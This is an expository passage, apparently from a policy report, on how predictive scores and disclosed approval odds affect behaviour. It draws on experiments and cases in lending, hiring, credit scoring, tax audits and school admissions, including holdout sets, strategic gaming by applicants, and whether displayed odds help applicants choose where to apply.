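A displayed prediction can also make itself true by changing how the scored person behaves. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* with 566 online participants who played the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and either keeps them or hands them all over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and can repay any amount, including nothing, without penalty. The investors were 25 people from an earlier pilot, and each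 unit was worth ten cents.

Borrowers first completed a questionnaire. A model trained on 1,048 earlier players used 12 of the borrowers' answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, enough for the investor to gain from investing. It was right 63% of the time on test data. One group of borrowers heard nothing about predictions. The others learned that either the model or human experts had made a prediction about them, and that the investor either had or had not seen it. Before learning their actual prediction, they stated what they would repay if it was favourable and if it was unfavourable. Bauer and Gill could therefore observe responses to predictions that the model would never have made.

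| What borrowers learned | Average repayment after a favourable prediction | Average repayment after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, seen by the investor | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model's prediction, not seen by the investor | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts' prediction, seen by the investor | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts' prediction, not seen by the investor | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Borrowers who did not hear about a prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. When the investor had seen the model's prediction, a favourable prediction raised repayments by 11% and an unfavourable one cut them by 25%.

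Wrong predictions caused most of the change. Borrowers who were inclined to return favours repaid 13.73 units without a prediction but 9.49 after an unfavourable one, a fall of 31%. Those who were less inclined to do so repaid 9.41 units without a prediction but 12.46 after a favourable one, a rise of 32%. Correct predictions had no significant effect. "Wrong" is a rough label, because the researchers inferred each borrower's inclination from a single survey question, which correctly classified only 63.4% of the borrowers who weren't told of a prediction.

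Bauer and Gill propose two explanations. The first is that borrowers anchor on the prediction when they judge what others expect of them, which could explain why predictions mattered even when the investor had not seen them. The second is that an unfavourable prediction gives borrowers a moral excuse, which psychologists call moral wiggle room. If an investor sees the prediction and invests anyway, the borrower can tell herself that the investor doesn't expect much back, and so keep more money without feeling guilty.

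Borrowers' reported beliefs fit both explanations. Without a prediction, they thought the investor expected 12.56 units. After an unfavourable prediction from the model, this fell to 9.14 if the investor had not seen the prediction and to 5.79 if the investor had. But borrowers reported these beliefs after choosing their repayments, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices, even though a correct guess earned them a small payment.

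The excuse seemed to work only when the prediction came from the model. Borrowers assumed that investors trusted experts more than the model, so when an investor overrode the experts, borrowers may have seen this as kindness and felt obliged to repay it. But investors actually expected the model and the experts to be about equally accurate.

Disclosure also made the model look more accurate. Given a random person who repaid more than 10 units and another who did not, the model ranked the first higher 56.7% of the time without disclosure and 60.3% with it, although the model had not changed. An investor who checked the model's record would have had slightly more reason to follow its predictions.

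The experiment shows that a wrong score can change behaviour, but the effects would probably be smaller in most workplaces and loan agreements. These borrowers made one decision, were not bound by a contract, did not risk their reputation, and could not dispute the prediction. Asking them to respond to both predictions may also have encouraged them to give different answers.

The result applies best to scores that predict what applicants will do after approval, such as whether they will repay a loan or perform well in a job. An employee who learns that her new employer's system predicted she would do badly might make less effort. Approval odds predict someone else's decision, so an applicant can't make them come true in the same way, though low odds could still discourage her from preparing a careful application. The result also makes repayment records a less independent check on approval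 scores when borrowers know what a model predicted about them, because the prediction may have affected whether they repaid.

More recent experiments offer weaker support than they first seem to. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) told 201 people that an AI had predicted their choice, then had them choose repeatedly between taking one box and taking two. The predictions were arbitrary and fixed in advance, yet their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over five rounds. The rise came from the group for whom the "AI" always predicted two boxes. The second box was always empty in that group, so people may simply have learned that taking both earned a dollar and taking only the second earned nothing.

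### Deciding a random share of cases without the score

An office can break the feedback loop by handling some cases without a prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. Its main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women fall ill, and a model retrained on the results will underestimate their risk. The paper proposes choosing some patients at random, treating them without calculating a score, and training the next model only on them.

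With approval odds the bias runs the other way, since reviewers' deference makes a wrong score look right, but the same remedy works. An office should still calculate the score for its score-free cases, record it and hide it from reviewers. In the two-group example, it would then have three figures for group A: a score of 30%, an approval rate of 36% when reviewers saw the score, and 40% when they did not. These figures give the true error, 10 points, and the score's influence:

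(40 − 36) / (40 − 30) = 0.4

This is the average weight reviewers gave the score, and nobody had to record a first judgment to obtain it. A system retrained only on the cases reviewed without the score would show about 40% for both groups after one round.

The office must choose the score-free cases at random. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for a holdout set. For the same reason, an office can't use the files where reviewers overrode the score, because those files are unusual. It must also exempt the score-free cases from automatic rejection, or it will learn nothing about low-scoring applicants.

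A holdout leaves some people without whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that, with a well-chosen holdout, the total loss need only grow in proportion to the population to the power of two-thirds. Eight times as many patients would mean about four times the loss, so the loss per person is smaller in a large system. For approval odds the loss may be small anyway, since which score officers saw had no detectable effect in the admissions experiment. The holdout would mainly take up reviewers' time, especially where the office normally uses scores to avoid reading files.

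Small offices have more trouble collecting enough files for precise estimates. If the office with 1,000 applications a year set aside 10% of them for score-free review, it would have about ten such files in each decile. Its estimate of the approval rate for applicants marked 30% would have a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. Setting aside half of all files would reduce this to about 13 points. To measure the 8-point gap that scores created between groups A and B with a margin of error of no more than 8 points, an office would need about 2,300 applications, split equally between the groups and between scored and score-free review.

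Getting consent for a holdout set is also difficult. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that including patients without informed consent could damage trust in the health system, but that using only volunteers could produce a biased model. Applicants who expected a low score would be especially keen to volunteer for review without one. An office could instead tell all applicants in advance that it picks a random share of applications to review without a score, and that applicants can't choose whether theirs is included.

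Hiding scores on some cases also doesn't undo the habituation effects Wang and Baiocchi describe, so a large office might randomly assign those cases to reviewers who work without scores all year.

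## Do applicants game a score they can see?

An applicant who can see her score may try to raise it, and organisations often give this as their reason for keeping scores secret. But some ways of raising a score benefit the organisation as well as the applicant.

### Gaming, improvement and correcting errors

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes a borrower who learns that lenders look at late payments and at debt relative to salary. She starts paying on time and borrows less. Her motive is strategic, but she also becomes a safer borrower, so this is improvement, unlike copying keywords into a CV.

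Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a system has learned from biased hiring decisions, and an applicant raises her score by changing the name on her application to avoid the bias. Cofone and Strandburg count this as error correction because the new score is closer to the one she deserves, even though raising it without becoming better qualified looks like gaming. Approval odds probably make such cases common, since they reproduce past reviewers' mistakes.

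People can also respond in ways that help nobody. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) cites Virginia Eubanks's argument that a family may avoid food stamps or public housing it needs if using them raises its risk score in child protection.

### When a cosmetic change pays

Computer scientists call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which an organisation publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each applicant then decides whether to change what the rule measures. An applicant picks the change that would get her accepted with the least effort or expense, and makes it only if acceptance is worth more to her than that. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school selected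 pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

With approval odds, a change raises the applicant's chances without guaranteeing success. It pays on average if

(new odds − old odds) × value of approval > cost of the change

Suppose the applicant with a 30% chance in the example office values approval at 10,000, and a cosmetic change costing 500 would raise her chance to 45%. The change is worth 0.15 × 10,000 = 1,500 to her, so she gains 1,000 on average.

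At that price, a change is worth making if it raises the chance of approval by more than 5 percentage points. In the example office, moving up one decile would do that for applicants in the sixth to ninth deciles. An applicant in the fourth decile would go from 5% to 8%, a gain worth only 300. Applicants just below the top therefore have the most reason to make a change, and the weakest have little.

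The calculation holds only if the reviewer follows the score completely, so that her real chance rises as much as the displayed odds. If reviewers gave the score a weight of 0.4, her chance would rise by 6 points, worth 600, which is slightly more than the change would cost. At any weight below a third, she would lose money. If the reviewer never saw the score and the office didn't use it to sort files, the change would help her only if it also impressed the reviewer. An office that shows odds only to applicants therefore faces much less risk from gaming than one that also uses them to rank or reject people.

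### What gaming does to everyone else

Suppose 100 applicants have high scores and 80 of them are qualified. If 50 unqualified applicants make the cosmetic change and also get high scores, only 80 of the 150 high scorers (53%) are qualified. An office with 100 places for this group that couldn't tell them apart would now approve about 53 qualified people instead of 80.

The qualified applicants who lost their places might make the same change next time. If everyone in the example office did so, the ranking would be roughly the same as at the start, but the 1,000 applicants would have spent a total of 500,000 competing for the same 200 places.

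One remedy is to expect applicants to game the score and set a higher threshold. Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs 10, and a place is worth 500 to every family. Parents will buy up to 49 books to get in, so the school can require 149 and admit exactly the families it wanted. But a family that has read all 100 of its books must now buy 49 more. Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by the accuracy of its decisions, so their model doesn't count this expense against the rule.

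They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. Spam is a good test of resistance to manipulation, but few people mind burdening spammers, while burdening honest applicants is a real concern.

Another remedy is to rely less on data that applicants can easily change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain that the more a decision depends on a piece of data, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. If the example office reduced the weight on the cosmetic feature until changing it added only 4 points, the change would be worth 400 and cost 500. Nobody would make it, and the feature would still distinguish good applicants from bad ones. However, qualified applicants who have the feature honestly would get less credit for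 it than the office's records justify.

Retraining the system on recent data may not stop applicants from gaming the score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a simulation in which a standard prediction rule had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated their behaviour and 3,961 when people did. When the developer refitted the rule to each period's data, the error fell to 626, rose to 4,332, fell to 619 and, after 1,000 rounds, was 11,612. The weight on the most informative behaviour dropped from 3.0 to 0.1 after the first refit and returned to 3.1 after the second, so people always had something new to manipulate. The size of these errors depends on the simulation's settings, but an office that retrains every year to fix gaming could see a similar cycle.

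### Rules that reward real effort

Hardt and colleagues treat every change an applicant makes as wasteful. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an organisation can design a rule that makes useful effort the applicant's best choice.

Their example is a course graded on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to her homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises her grade more than studying does. If both marks count equally, studying is better because it adds 4 points in total per hour, while cheating or copying adds 3. With these figures, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

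This doesn't always work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, she could get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, so no weighting of the two marks would persuade her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage a particular kind of effort, a weighted sum can too.

A year of relevant experience might improve an applicant's CV, work sample and reference, while copied keywords improve only the CV. A score that draws on all three gives her more reason to gain the experience. This also supports disclosure, because she cannot work towards a standard she doesn't know about.

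She also needs time. An applicant with a deadline next week can't gain a year of experience, so a cosmetic change may be her only option. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that when gaming is an easier way past a single threshold than improving, a one-off decision can't encourage improvement without outside help, such as a subsidy. It proposes a series of levels through which people can rise or fall over time. Under some conditions, honest effort then becomes the best long-term strategy, even though gaming is still easier at each step. This could suit repeat borrowers or people renewing licences better than someone applying once for a job.

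How developers train a system can also matter. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compares systems trained on the assumption that some applicants will improve with systems trained on the assumption that applicants will only game. The first kind produced more improvement on four of five datasets. These results come from models of how people respond, so they show what a well-designed rule could encourage but not what real applicants would do.

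### Who can afford to respond

The same cosmetic change can cost one applicant more than another. Suppose it is worth 1,500 to each of two equally qualified people. One can make it by paying a coach 500, but the other would have to take unpaid leave and lose 2,000. Only the first will make the change, and her score will rise above the other's.

Raising the threshold can make this worse. If the school asks for 149 books, a family with 60 books that is willing to spend 900 can buy enough to get in. A family with 100 books that can afford only 20 more is rejected, even though it is the kind of family the school wanted.

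Secrecy does not remove the inequality. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that it favours insiders who know how the system works, and that people learn about the system anyway by observing its decisions. An applicant whose friend works in the office may learn what counts, while everyone else has to guess. Publishing the same guidance for all applicants removes that advantage, though some will still be less able to afford the changes.

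### What each kind of disclosure reveals

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when four conditions hold. The score must rely on loose substitutes for what the organisation cares about. The disclosure must concern something applicants can change. Applicants must expect to gain more from changing it than they give up to do so. The change must raise their score without making them more deserving.

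Their earlier article describes a case that doesn't meet the second condition. An employer's system scores tall applicants higher for a job restocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't make herself taller, but she can point out that she would be quicker at filling the lower shelves. Disclosure lets her challenge the criterion and gives her no way to game it.

Forms of disclosure also differ in how much they help someone who wants to game the score.

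| What the applicant sees | What she can learn | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| One score after the decision | How the system rated her, but not why | Low |
| A new score after every edit | Which edits raise the score, and by how much | High if edits are free and unlimited |
| The main reasons for her score | What counted against her, but often not how much | Depends on how cheaply she can change those things |
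| The full formula | The effect of every possible change | High if the formula is simple and relies on things that are easy to fake |

If the applicant sees only one score, she has to guess how much an edit would raise it. If she thinks a particular edit has a one-in-four chance of adding 15 points, it is worth 375 to her, so she shouldn't pay 500 for it. With unlimited rescoring, she can find out what the edit would add without understanding the system. If the system is complicated, rescoring could help her more than seeing the formula, which might combine hundreds of features in ways that few people could follow.

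An office that lets applicants test changes can reduce the risk of gaming by showing a band instead of an exact figure. If "medium" covers everything from 12% to 30%, an applicant whose edits raise her odds from 12% to 18% won't see any difference. The office can also limit the number of attempts, or let applicants test only changes it would welcome, such as another qualification.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) develops a further compromise, in which the organisation reveals a range of possible rules but not the exact one. If an applicant knows only that a change will add between 2 and 15 points, the change could be worth anything from 200 to 1,500 to her, so a cautious person would not spend 500 on it. The vagueness could also discourage her from taking a course that would make her better qualified.

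In almost any system, it is safe to publish what the score predicts and which past cases the developer used, because applicants can't change either. Showing an applicant the data held about her is also usually low-risk, especially when the data comes from a third party, and it lets her correct mistakes.

### What happened when recruitment tools kept their scores hidden

Applicants can raise a score they cannot see, which makes secrecy a weaker defence against gaming. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group created ten identical listings for a legal job and ten for a technology job. One staff member applied for each job with a CV they had written and then with one that ChatGPT had written using the advertisement.

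The ChatGPT CVs scored higher on both platforms, although they contained unfilled placeholders for a degree or dissertation topic. For the technology job, Talenteria scored the human CV 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 and the ChatGPT CV 4.4 to 4.57. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) says both versions used true information about the same person, so the higher score did not reflect better qualifications.

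Nobody had to see a score or a formula to get this result. The advertisement already told applicants which words the employer was likely to value, and using them cost almost nothing. Hiding the score would not have protected these employers from gaming. (The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the human CVs were deliberately brief and listed only education and work experience. A human CV tailored to the job might have done better.)

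The tests also found that identical applications could get different scores, which would make repeated scoring risky. Talenteria scored the same human CV for the legal job between 5.5 and 7.23. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten identical applications would have failed. If applicants could resubmit and keep their best score, they could improve their chances without changing anything. An applicant with a two-in-ten chance of failing each time would have only a 4% chance of failing twice, if the scores varied independently. An applicant comparing two drafts could also easily mistake random variation for the effect of an edit.

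These were small tests with two candidates, using free trials in early 2026. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since updated its models and scoring, and that some results might not reflect the current product. Talenteria (2026) also described its software as support for recruiters, not a replacement for them. Manatal did not respond. The tests show that applicants could raise a hidden score with little effort, but not how many do so or whether it gets them hired.

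Chad Markey, a medical student applying for US residency posts, went further in trying to understand a hidden system. According to Labor Days, an employment-law column summarising a WIRED report, he received only rejections while similar applicants were getting interviews. He suspected that software called Thalamus Cortex had penalised him for attributing periods of leave to "personal reasons". He had been receiving treatment for a life-threatening illness.

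Markey created data on 6,000 imaginary applicants and used AI coding tools to rebuild the system from the company's patents. His version strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of leave over "personal reasons". The company denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in his cycle, although it uses AI to make grades from different schools comparable. Markey may therefore have rebuilt a system that the patents described but the company never used on him.

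The case shows two weaknesses of secrecy. A determined applicant with technical skills can learn how a hidden system might work, while most applicants can't. And if his reconstruction is wrong, he may change his application to satisfy a rule that doesn't exist. An applicant in Markey's position might reveal a serious illness for this reason. That would be closer to correcting a misunderstanding than to gaming, but he would give up his privacy and possibly gain nothing.

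### A credit score with a published formula

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, launched an unusually open score in March 2026. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reported that consumers and companies would see the same score for the first time, and that consumers could work out exactly how SCHUFA had calculated it. The score runs from 100 to 999 and depends on 12 criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the maximum points for each, which are grouped below.

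| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| No missed payments on record | 264 |
| Long-held bank account, credit card and address | 244 |
| Few recent applications for accounts, cards and other contracts | 216 |
| Type, age and repayment of loans, including having a mortgage | 237 |
| A completed identity check | 38 |
| Total | 999 |

Just over half the points come from paying bills and from staying with the same bank, card and address. Publishing these criteria gives applicants few ways to game them, because those who start paying bills on time have really improved, and nobody can quickly build a 20-year history with a bank.

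Other points are easier to get. Someone with 750 points and no identity check could complete one and reach 788, moving from "good" to "excellent", which starts at 776. This would not make her more likely to repay a loan, though the lender could be more confident about who she was. A published formula encourages both good payment habits and tactics aimed at the score. Vogt (2026), in *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*, passes on advice to pay bills on time and to make applications for new accounts close together, because SCHUFA counts several within 28 days as one.

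Publishing the formula may also discourage sensible decisions. Keeping the same address for 20 years or more earns up to 94 points. Someone with 800 points who moves for a better job could fall to 706, which SCHUFA classes as only "acceptable", even though her higher salary makes her a safer borrower. She would lose the same points if the formula were secret, but she wouldn't know why. Knowing the formula lets her object to the criterion, but it might also lead her to turn down the job.

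It is too early to tell whether publication has made the score less accurate, because borrowers take time to default and many lenders still use the old scores. *Neuer Schufa Score* reported soon after the launch that only about a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's industry scores were receiving the new one. The others have until the end of 2028 to switch. When SCHUFA compared the new score with its previous score for banks, 83% of people stayed in the same class, but this reflects the change of formula, not how people responded to it.

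Press reports have already cast doubt on the promise that everyone would see the same score. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) relays an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA has other models besides the public score, including one for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the accusation of secrecy.

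Odysseas Papadimitriou predicted something similar in 2012, writing that banks would respond to published formulas by building private scores. But fear of gaming may not be the reason here, since a mortgage lender could want a more precise estimate for a very large loan. Either way, a borrower who improves her public score can't be sure she has improved the one her lender uses.

### Fraud and tax-audit scores

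The case for secrecy is much stronger when a score decides whom to investigate. Suppose a taxpayer could save 2,000 by hiding some income but would pay a penalty of 10,000 if an audit caught him. If the tax office's score gives him a 30% chance of an audit, he can expect to lose 3,000 in penalties, which is more than he would save. If he learns what triggers an audit and avoids it, his chance of an audit might fall to 5%, from random checks alone. His expected penalty would then be only 500, so cheating would be worthwhile.

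Disclosure here also brings fewer benefits than it does for applicants. A tax cheat already knows that he should declare the income, whereas a job seeker may need to be told which qualification she lacks. Unlike applicants, who want the organisation to assess them, people who commit fraud want to escape its attention altogether. Cofone and Strandburg call this avoidance and say it is rarely useful outside law enforcement.

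Even an audit score does not need complete secrecy. A tax office can reveal what its score predicts, how often it flags honest people and whether it does so more often in some groups, because a cheat could not use this information to avoid an audit. Cofone and Strandburg propose that an organisation should have to explain itself if its score shows large differences between groups and, if necessary, disclose more. The organisation can show the sensitive details to an independent auditor. They also warn against taking claims about gaming at face value, since an organisation with an inaccurate or biased score has other reasons to hide it.

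A benefits office might reasonably tell claimants how likely they are to qualify and what evidence would help, while keeping secret the signals that prompt a fraud inspection. If it wanted to hide the approval odds as well, it should be able to explain which criteria claimants could easily fake and why checking documents would not catch the fakes.

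## Do the odds help applicants choose where to apply?

An applicant who has no time to improve her application can still use approval odds to decide whether to send it. Most of the evidence on this comes from school and college admissions, where several authorities have shown students their chances and researchers have recorded where the students then applied. The students generally chose better. The main exception is in the United States, where strong students who saw how past applicants had fared became less likely to apply to the most selective colleges.

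### When low odds should stop an application

Suppose an application costs 50 in fees and time, and success is worth 1,000 to the applicant. She should apply if

odds × 1,000 > 50

which means odds above 5%. If the screen shows 4%, she can expect to get back only 40 for her 50, so she stays away. But if her true chance is 8%, the application was worth 80, and the display has cost her 30 on average. The opposite error is cheaper in this example. If she sees 8% when the truth is 4%, she applies and loses 10 on average.

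An error in the odds matters only if it moves an applicant across the 5% line. Someone who sees 30% when her true chance is 50% would apply either way. In the example office, the 300 applicants in the bottom three deciles have odds of 1%, 2% and 4%, and reviewers approve seven of them. If all 300 had known their odds and stayed away, they would have saved 15,000 in costs and given up approvals worth 7,000. Accurate odds would therefore help this group as a whole, but an error of a few points could mislead many of them.

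The odds that make applying worthwhile also differ between people. An applicant who has to take unpaid leave to prepare her application, at a total cost of 200, needs odds above 20%. That is a reason to show her the odds and let her decide, instead of labelling the application "not recommended".

Even inaccurate odds can help if the applicant's own guess would have been worse.

### Chilean families expected places they were unlikely to get

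In Chile, families send one ranked list of schools to a national system, and an algorithm assigns the places. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) shows why families need to know their odds, even though they can do no better than to list the schools they like in order of preference. Finding out about a school takes visits and phone calls, and many families stop looking once they think they have a place.

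The Chilean government surveyed 48,929 applicants. The most common reason for not adding another school, which 35% gave, was that they expected a place at one already on their list. But applicants who ran some risk of getting no place overestimated their chances of getting one by 32 percentage points on average, and those with almost no chance estimated it at nearly 70%.

Chile's application website warned families whose predicted risk of getting no school place was at least 30%. Researchers compared families just above that cut-off with similar families just below it, who saw no warning. The warning led 21.6% of families to add schools to their applications. Those families cut their risk of getting no place by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%, and their children went to schools that did more to raise test scores. Averaged over everyone who saw the warning, including the large majority who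 did not respond, the risk fell by about three points.

New Haven, Connecticut, emailed similar warnings with a link to a simulator, where families could see their chances under different lists. Near the cut-off, 13.8% of applicants lengthened their lists, and they reduced their risk by 42%.

When officials only encouraged families to add schools, without telling them their risk, behaviour did not change in either place. Few children enrolled in the schools that gave them places when the Chilean system required families to add schools without explaining why.

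In both cities and the countryside, bad news made people apply more widely. They could do this because adding a school to the list took only the effort of finding it and did not harm the family's chances elsewhere. Someone who learns that her odds are poor at one employer has the same reason to look at others, but she has to find them herself and write a new application for each.

College applicants also make the opposite mistake. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) found that close to 40% of Chilean applicants left their favourite degree programme off their lists. About 11% of those students had some chance of getting in and would have gained by listing it. Students who were too pessimistic about their chances left out favourites, while those who were too optimistic left out safe options. Both errors were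 more common among students with low test scores and those from public schools.

The researchers gave randomly chosen applicants a personal web page showing their chances at each programme on their list. These students were 10% more likely to change their lists than students who did not see their chances. Seeing the chances made students whose first list would not have got them a place 44% more likely to get one. It made students who were already going to get a place 20% more likely to get one they ranked higher. Chile extended the policy nationwide in 2023, and the researchers estimate that this roughly doubled the chance that a student without a place would get one.

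This evidence is strong because it includes a randomised trial and a national programme that gave similar results. But the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Christopher Neilson, who worked on both Chilean studies, founded a company that holds contracts with the education ministry for school assignment.

A large experiment in one of China's poorest provinces supports the same conclusion. Ye, in *Improving College Choice in Centralized Admissions*, gave some of 32,834 students a guidebook on using predicted admission chances to choose colleges, and gave others both the guidebook and a school workshop. Students who followed the advice went to colleges that matched their academic level more closely, and their preferences hardly changed.

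### Naviance and the most selective colleges

American students often judge their chances from Naviance, a college-planning website available to more than 40% of the country's high-school students. For each college, it plots the grades and test scores of past applicants from the student's school and marks which of them the college accepted. Dashed lines show the average grade and score of the accepted students. The graphs don't give odds, so students have to estimate their own from the dots.

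*Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (Mulhern, 2021) found that students shifted their applications towards colleges whose admissions graphs they could see, especially if the graph suggested a good chance. The study covered one school district, which hid a college's graph unless at least five earlier students had applied there. According to EdSurge's *Naviance Wields Much Power and Influence in College Admissions, Harvard Researcher Finds* (2019), a visible graph made students 20% more likely to apply to a college on average, and 53% more likely for in-state public colleges. Black, Hispanic and low-income students responded most. For them, each additional relevant graph for an in-state public college raised enrolment in four-year colleges by 2.3 percentage points.

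But students also sent fewer applications to colleges where they were unsure of getting in. The dashed lines seem to be partly responsible. They mark the average for accepted students, and about half of accepted students fall below it, so a student below the line can still get in. *How Student Misinterpretation of College Admissions Data Reduces College Aspirations*, a conference paper on a district in a mid-Atlantic state, found that students were 10% more likely to apply if their grades were just above the line than just below it. Students on either side had almost the same grades and chance of admission, so the difference came from the display.

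An office could cause the same misunderstanding with approval odds. Based on the table's figures, the applicants the example office approves had average odds of about 46%. If the screen showed that average, an applicant with odds of 30% might give up because she was well below it, even though her chance is one and a half times the average applicant's.

Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues looked for this kind of discouragement in a much larger sample in *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching* (2023). They compared applications from about 70,000 students at 220 public high schools before and after each school adopted Naviance. A student "undermatched" if she applied only to colleges less selective than her test scores would suggest. Among the roughly 17,000 students with the highest scores, undermatching rose from 15% to 24%. There was no clear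 effect on the other students.

The strongest applicants in this group were less affected than those just below them. Before Naviance, students who scored 31 out of 36 on the ACT, a college entrance test, undermatched about as often as students who scored 35, but afterwards they did so nearly twice as often. They may have seen that they were just below the average line at the most selective colleges, where they still had a reasonable chance.

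A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. But schools adopted Naviance in different years, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for students' grades, scores and backgrounds. They had no data on where students enrolled. Some undermatching may be sensible, since a student with a 2% chance might have better uses for the fee, though if a place at a very selective college is worth 20 times the cost of applying, it makes sense for anyone with more than a 5% chance to apply.

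PowerSchool, which owns Naviance, replied that 38% of the six million applications its platform handles each year go to colleges that would be a stretch for the student, and that such applications are increasing. In The Hechinger Report's *Two studies find scattergrams reduce applications to elite colleges*, half a dozen college counsellors also said they generally didn't see strong students becoming discouraged. One thought students were, if anything, applying to too many colleges that were out of reach. Neither reply settles whether the graphs discourage students, because those students might have been even more ambitious without them.

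The Chilean websites calculated each student's risk and suggested what to do about it, whereas students using Naviance had to compare themselves with an average. Tomkins and colleagues propose shading the range in which applicants are competitive and encouraging students to plan a mix of safe and ambitious applications. Both ideas seem sensible, but designers should test them on students first.

### Low odds can also discourage research

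People don't always know whether they want what they are applying for. Researching a school or a job takes effort, and someone who expects to be refused has little reason to do it. Artemov and Pan (2026) therefore asked, in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, whether it would be better to give students only partial information about their admission chances.

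In the model, three students take turns, in random order, choosing between two schools. School A has one seat and pays the student 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays each student either 40 or 10, drawn independently with equal probability. A student can pay to find out her own payoff at B before choosing. If she doesn't, she prefers A, because B pays 25 on average.

For the student who chooses first, this research is worth 5, because half the time she discovers that B is worth 10 more to her than A. If she does the research, she leaves A free half the time, which makes research worth 2.5 to the second student. Suppose research costs 3. If the students know their places in the order, only the first will do it. If the first two know only that they are not last, each expects research to be worth 3.75 (the average of 5 and 2.5), provided that the other does it too.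 Both then do the research, and they leave A free for the third student more often. The three students' combined payoff, after costs, rises from 84.50 to 85.25 on average.

The theory therefore predicts that partial disclosure works best at this price. But when Artemov and Pan tested it on 180 people in a Melbourne laboratory, groups in which everyone knew their exact place earned the most, followed by groups with partial knowledge and then groups with no information.

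The reason seems to be that vagueness made the problem harder. A participant who did not know her place had to work out what others would do from every position and how that would affect her. 40% of people who knew their places correctly treated other people's research as a reason to do more of their own, compared with 19% of those who knew nothing. People made mistakes even when the experimenters told them the chance that A would be free. About 17% were willing to pay for research when that chance was zero and the answer couldn't affect their choice, apparently out of curiosity.

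The laboratory experiment had small stakes, but it weakens the case for deliberately vague odds. An office that shows weak applicants a broad range of odds to keep them interested may mostly confuse them.

### When many applicants get the same advice

Even accurate odds can become wrong once enough applicants act on them. More people tend to apply to a school that looks easy to get into, which makes it harder, while fewer apply to one that looks hopeless, which gives those who do a better chance. The approval scores in the example with groups A and B could have the opposite problem, becoming accurate only because reviewers followed them.

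Suppose a high-school programme has 60 places and usually gets 40 applicants, so everyone gets in. The school authority tells another 200 students that they are almost certain of a place, and a fifth of them apply. The programme now has 80 applicants for 60 places, and if it chooses at random, each has a 75% chance of a place. If the authority had told only 100 students, 20 would have applied and everyone would have got in.

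New York City faces this problem because it shows every high-school applicant a low, medium or high chance at most programmes. Chiang and colleagues, who include staff from the city's schools department, simulated what would happen if the city recommended to each student every good nearby programme where they had a "high" chance. Acceptance rates fell steeply as more students followed the advice. Students with the fewest good programmes nearby suffered most, because the same few programmes appeared on all their lists.

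The team's solution was to limit how many students received a recommendation for each programme. In the 2025–26 admissions round, they tested this in a randomised trial at middle schools that had sent few students to such programmes. Among 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. Among 822 who received none, 10.5% applied to a programme the team would have recommended. In the first group, 5.6% got a place at one of these programmes, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected any of the students who received the advice. The limits did no visible harm, but the trial involved too few students to cause much crowding by themselves in a city this size, so the evidence that limits prevent crowding comes mainly from the simulations.

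Crowding was less of a problem in Chile. Most of the families who added schools after a warning and gained a place got into schools with empty seats, and students who saw their college chances did not all move towards the same programmes. Publishing odds is safest where there are spare places or where applicants want different things.

New York has also told students their lottery numbers since 2022, after parents campaigned for it. The city uses these random numbers to break ties, so a student with a good number can get into schools that most students can't. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) argues that revealing the numbers can leave students worse off as a group.

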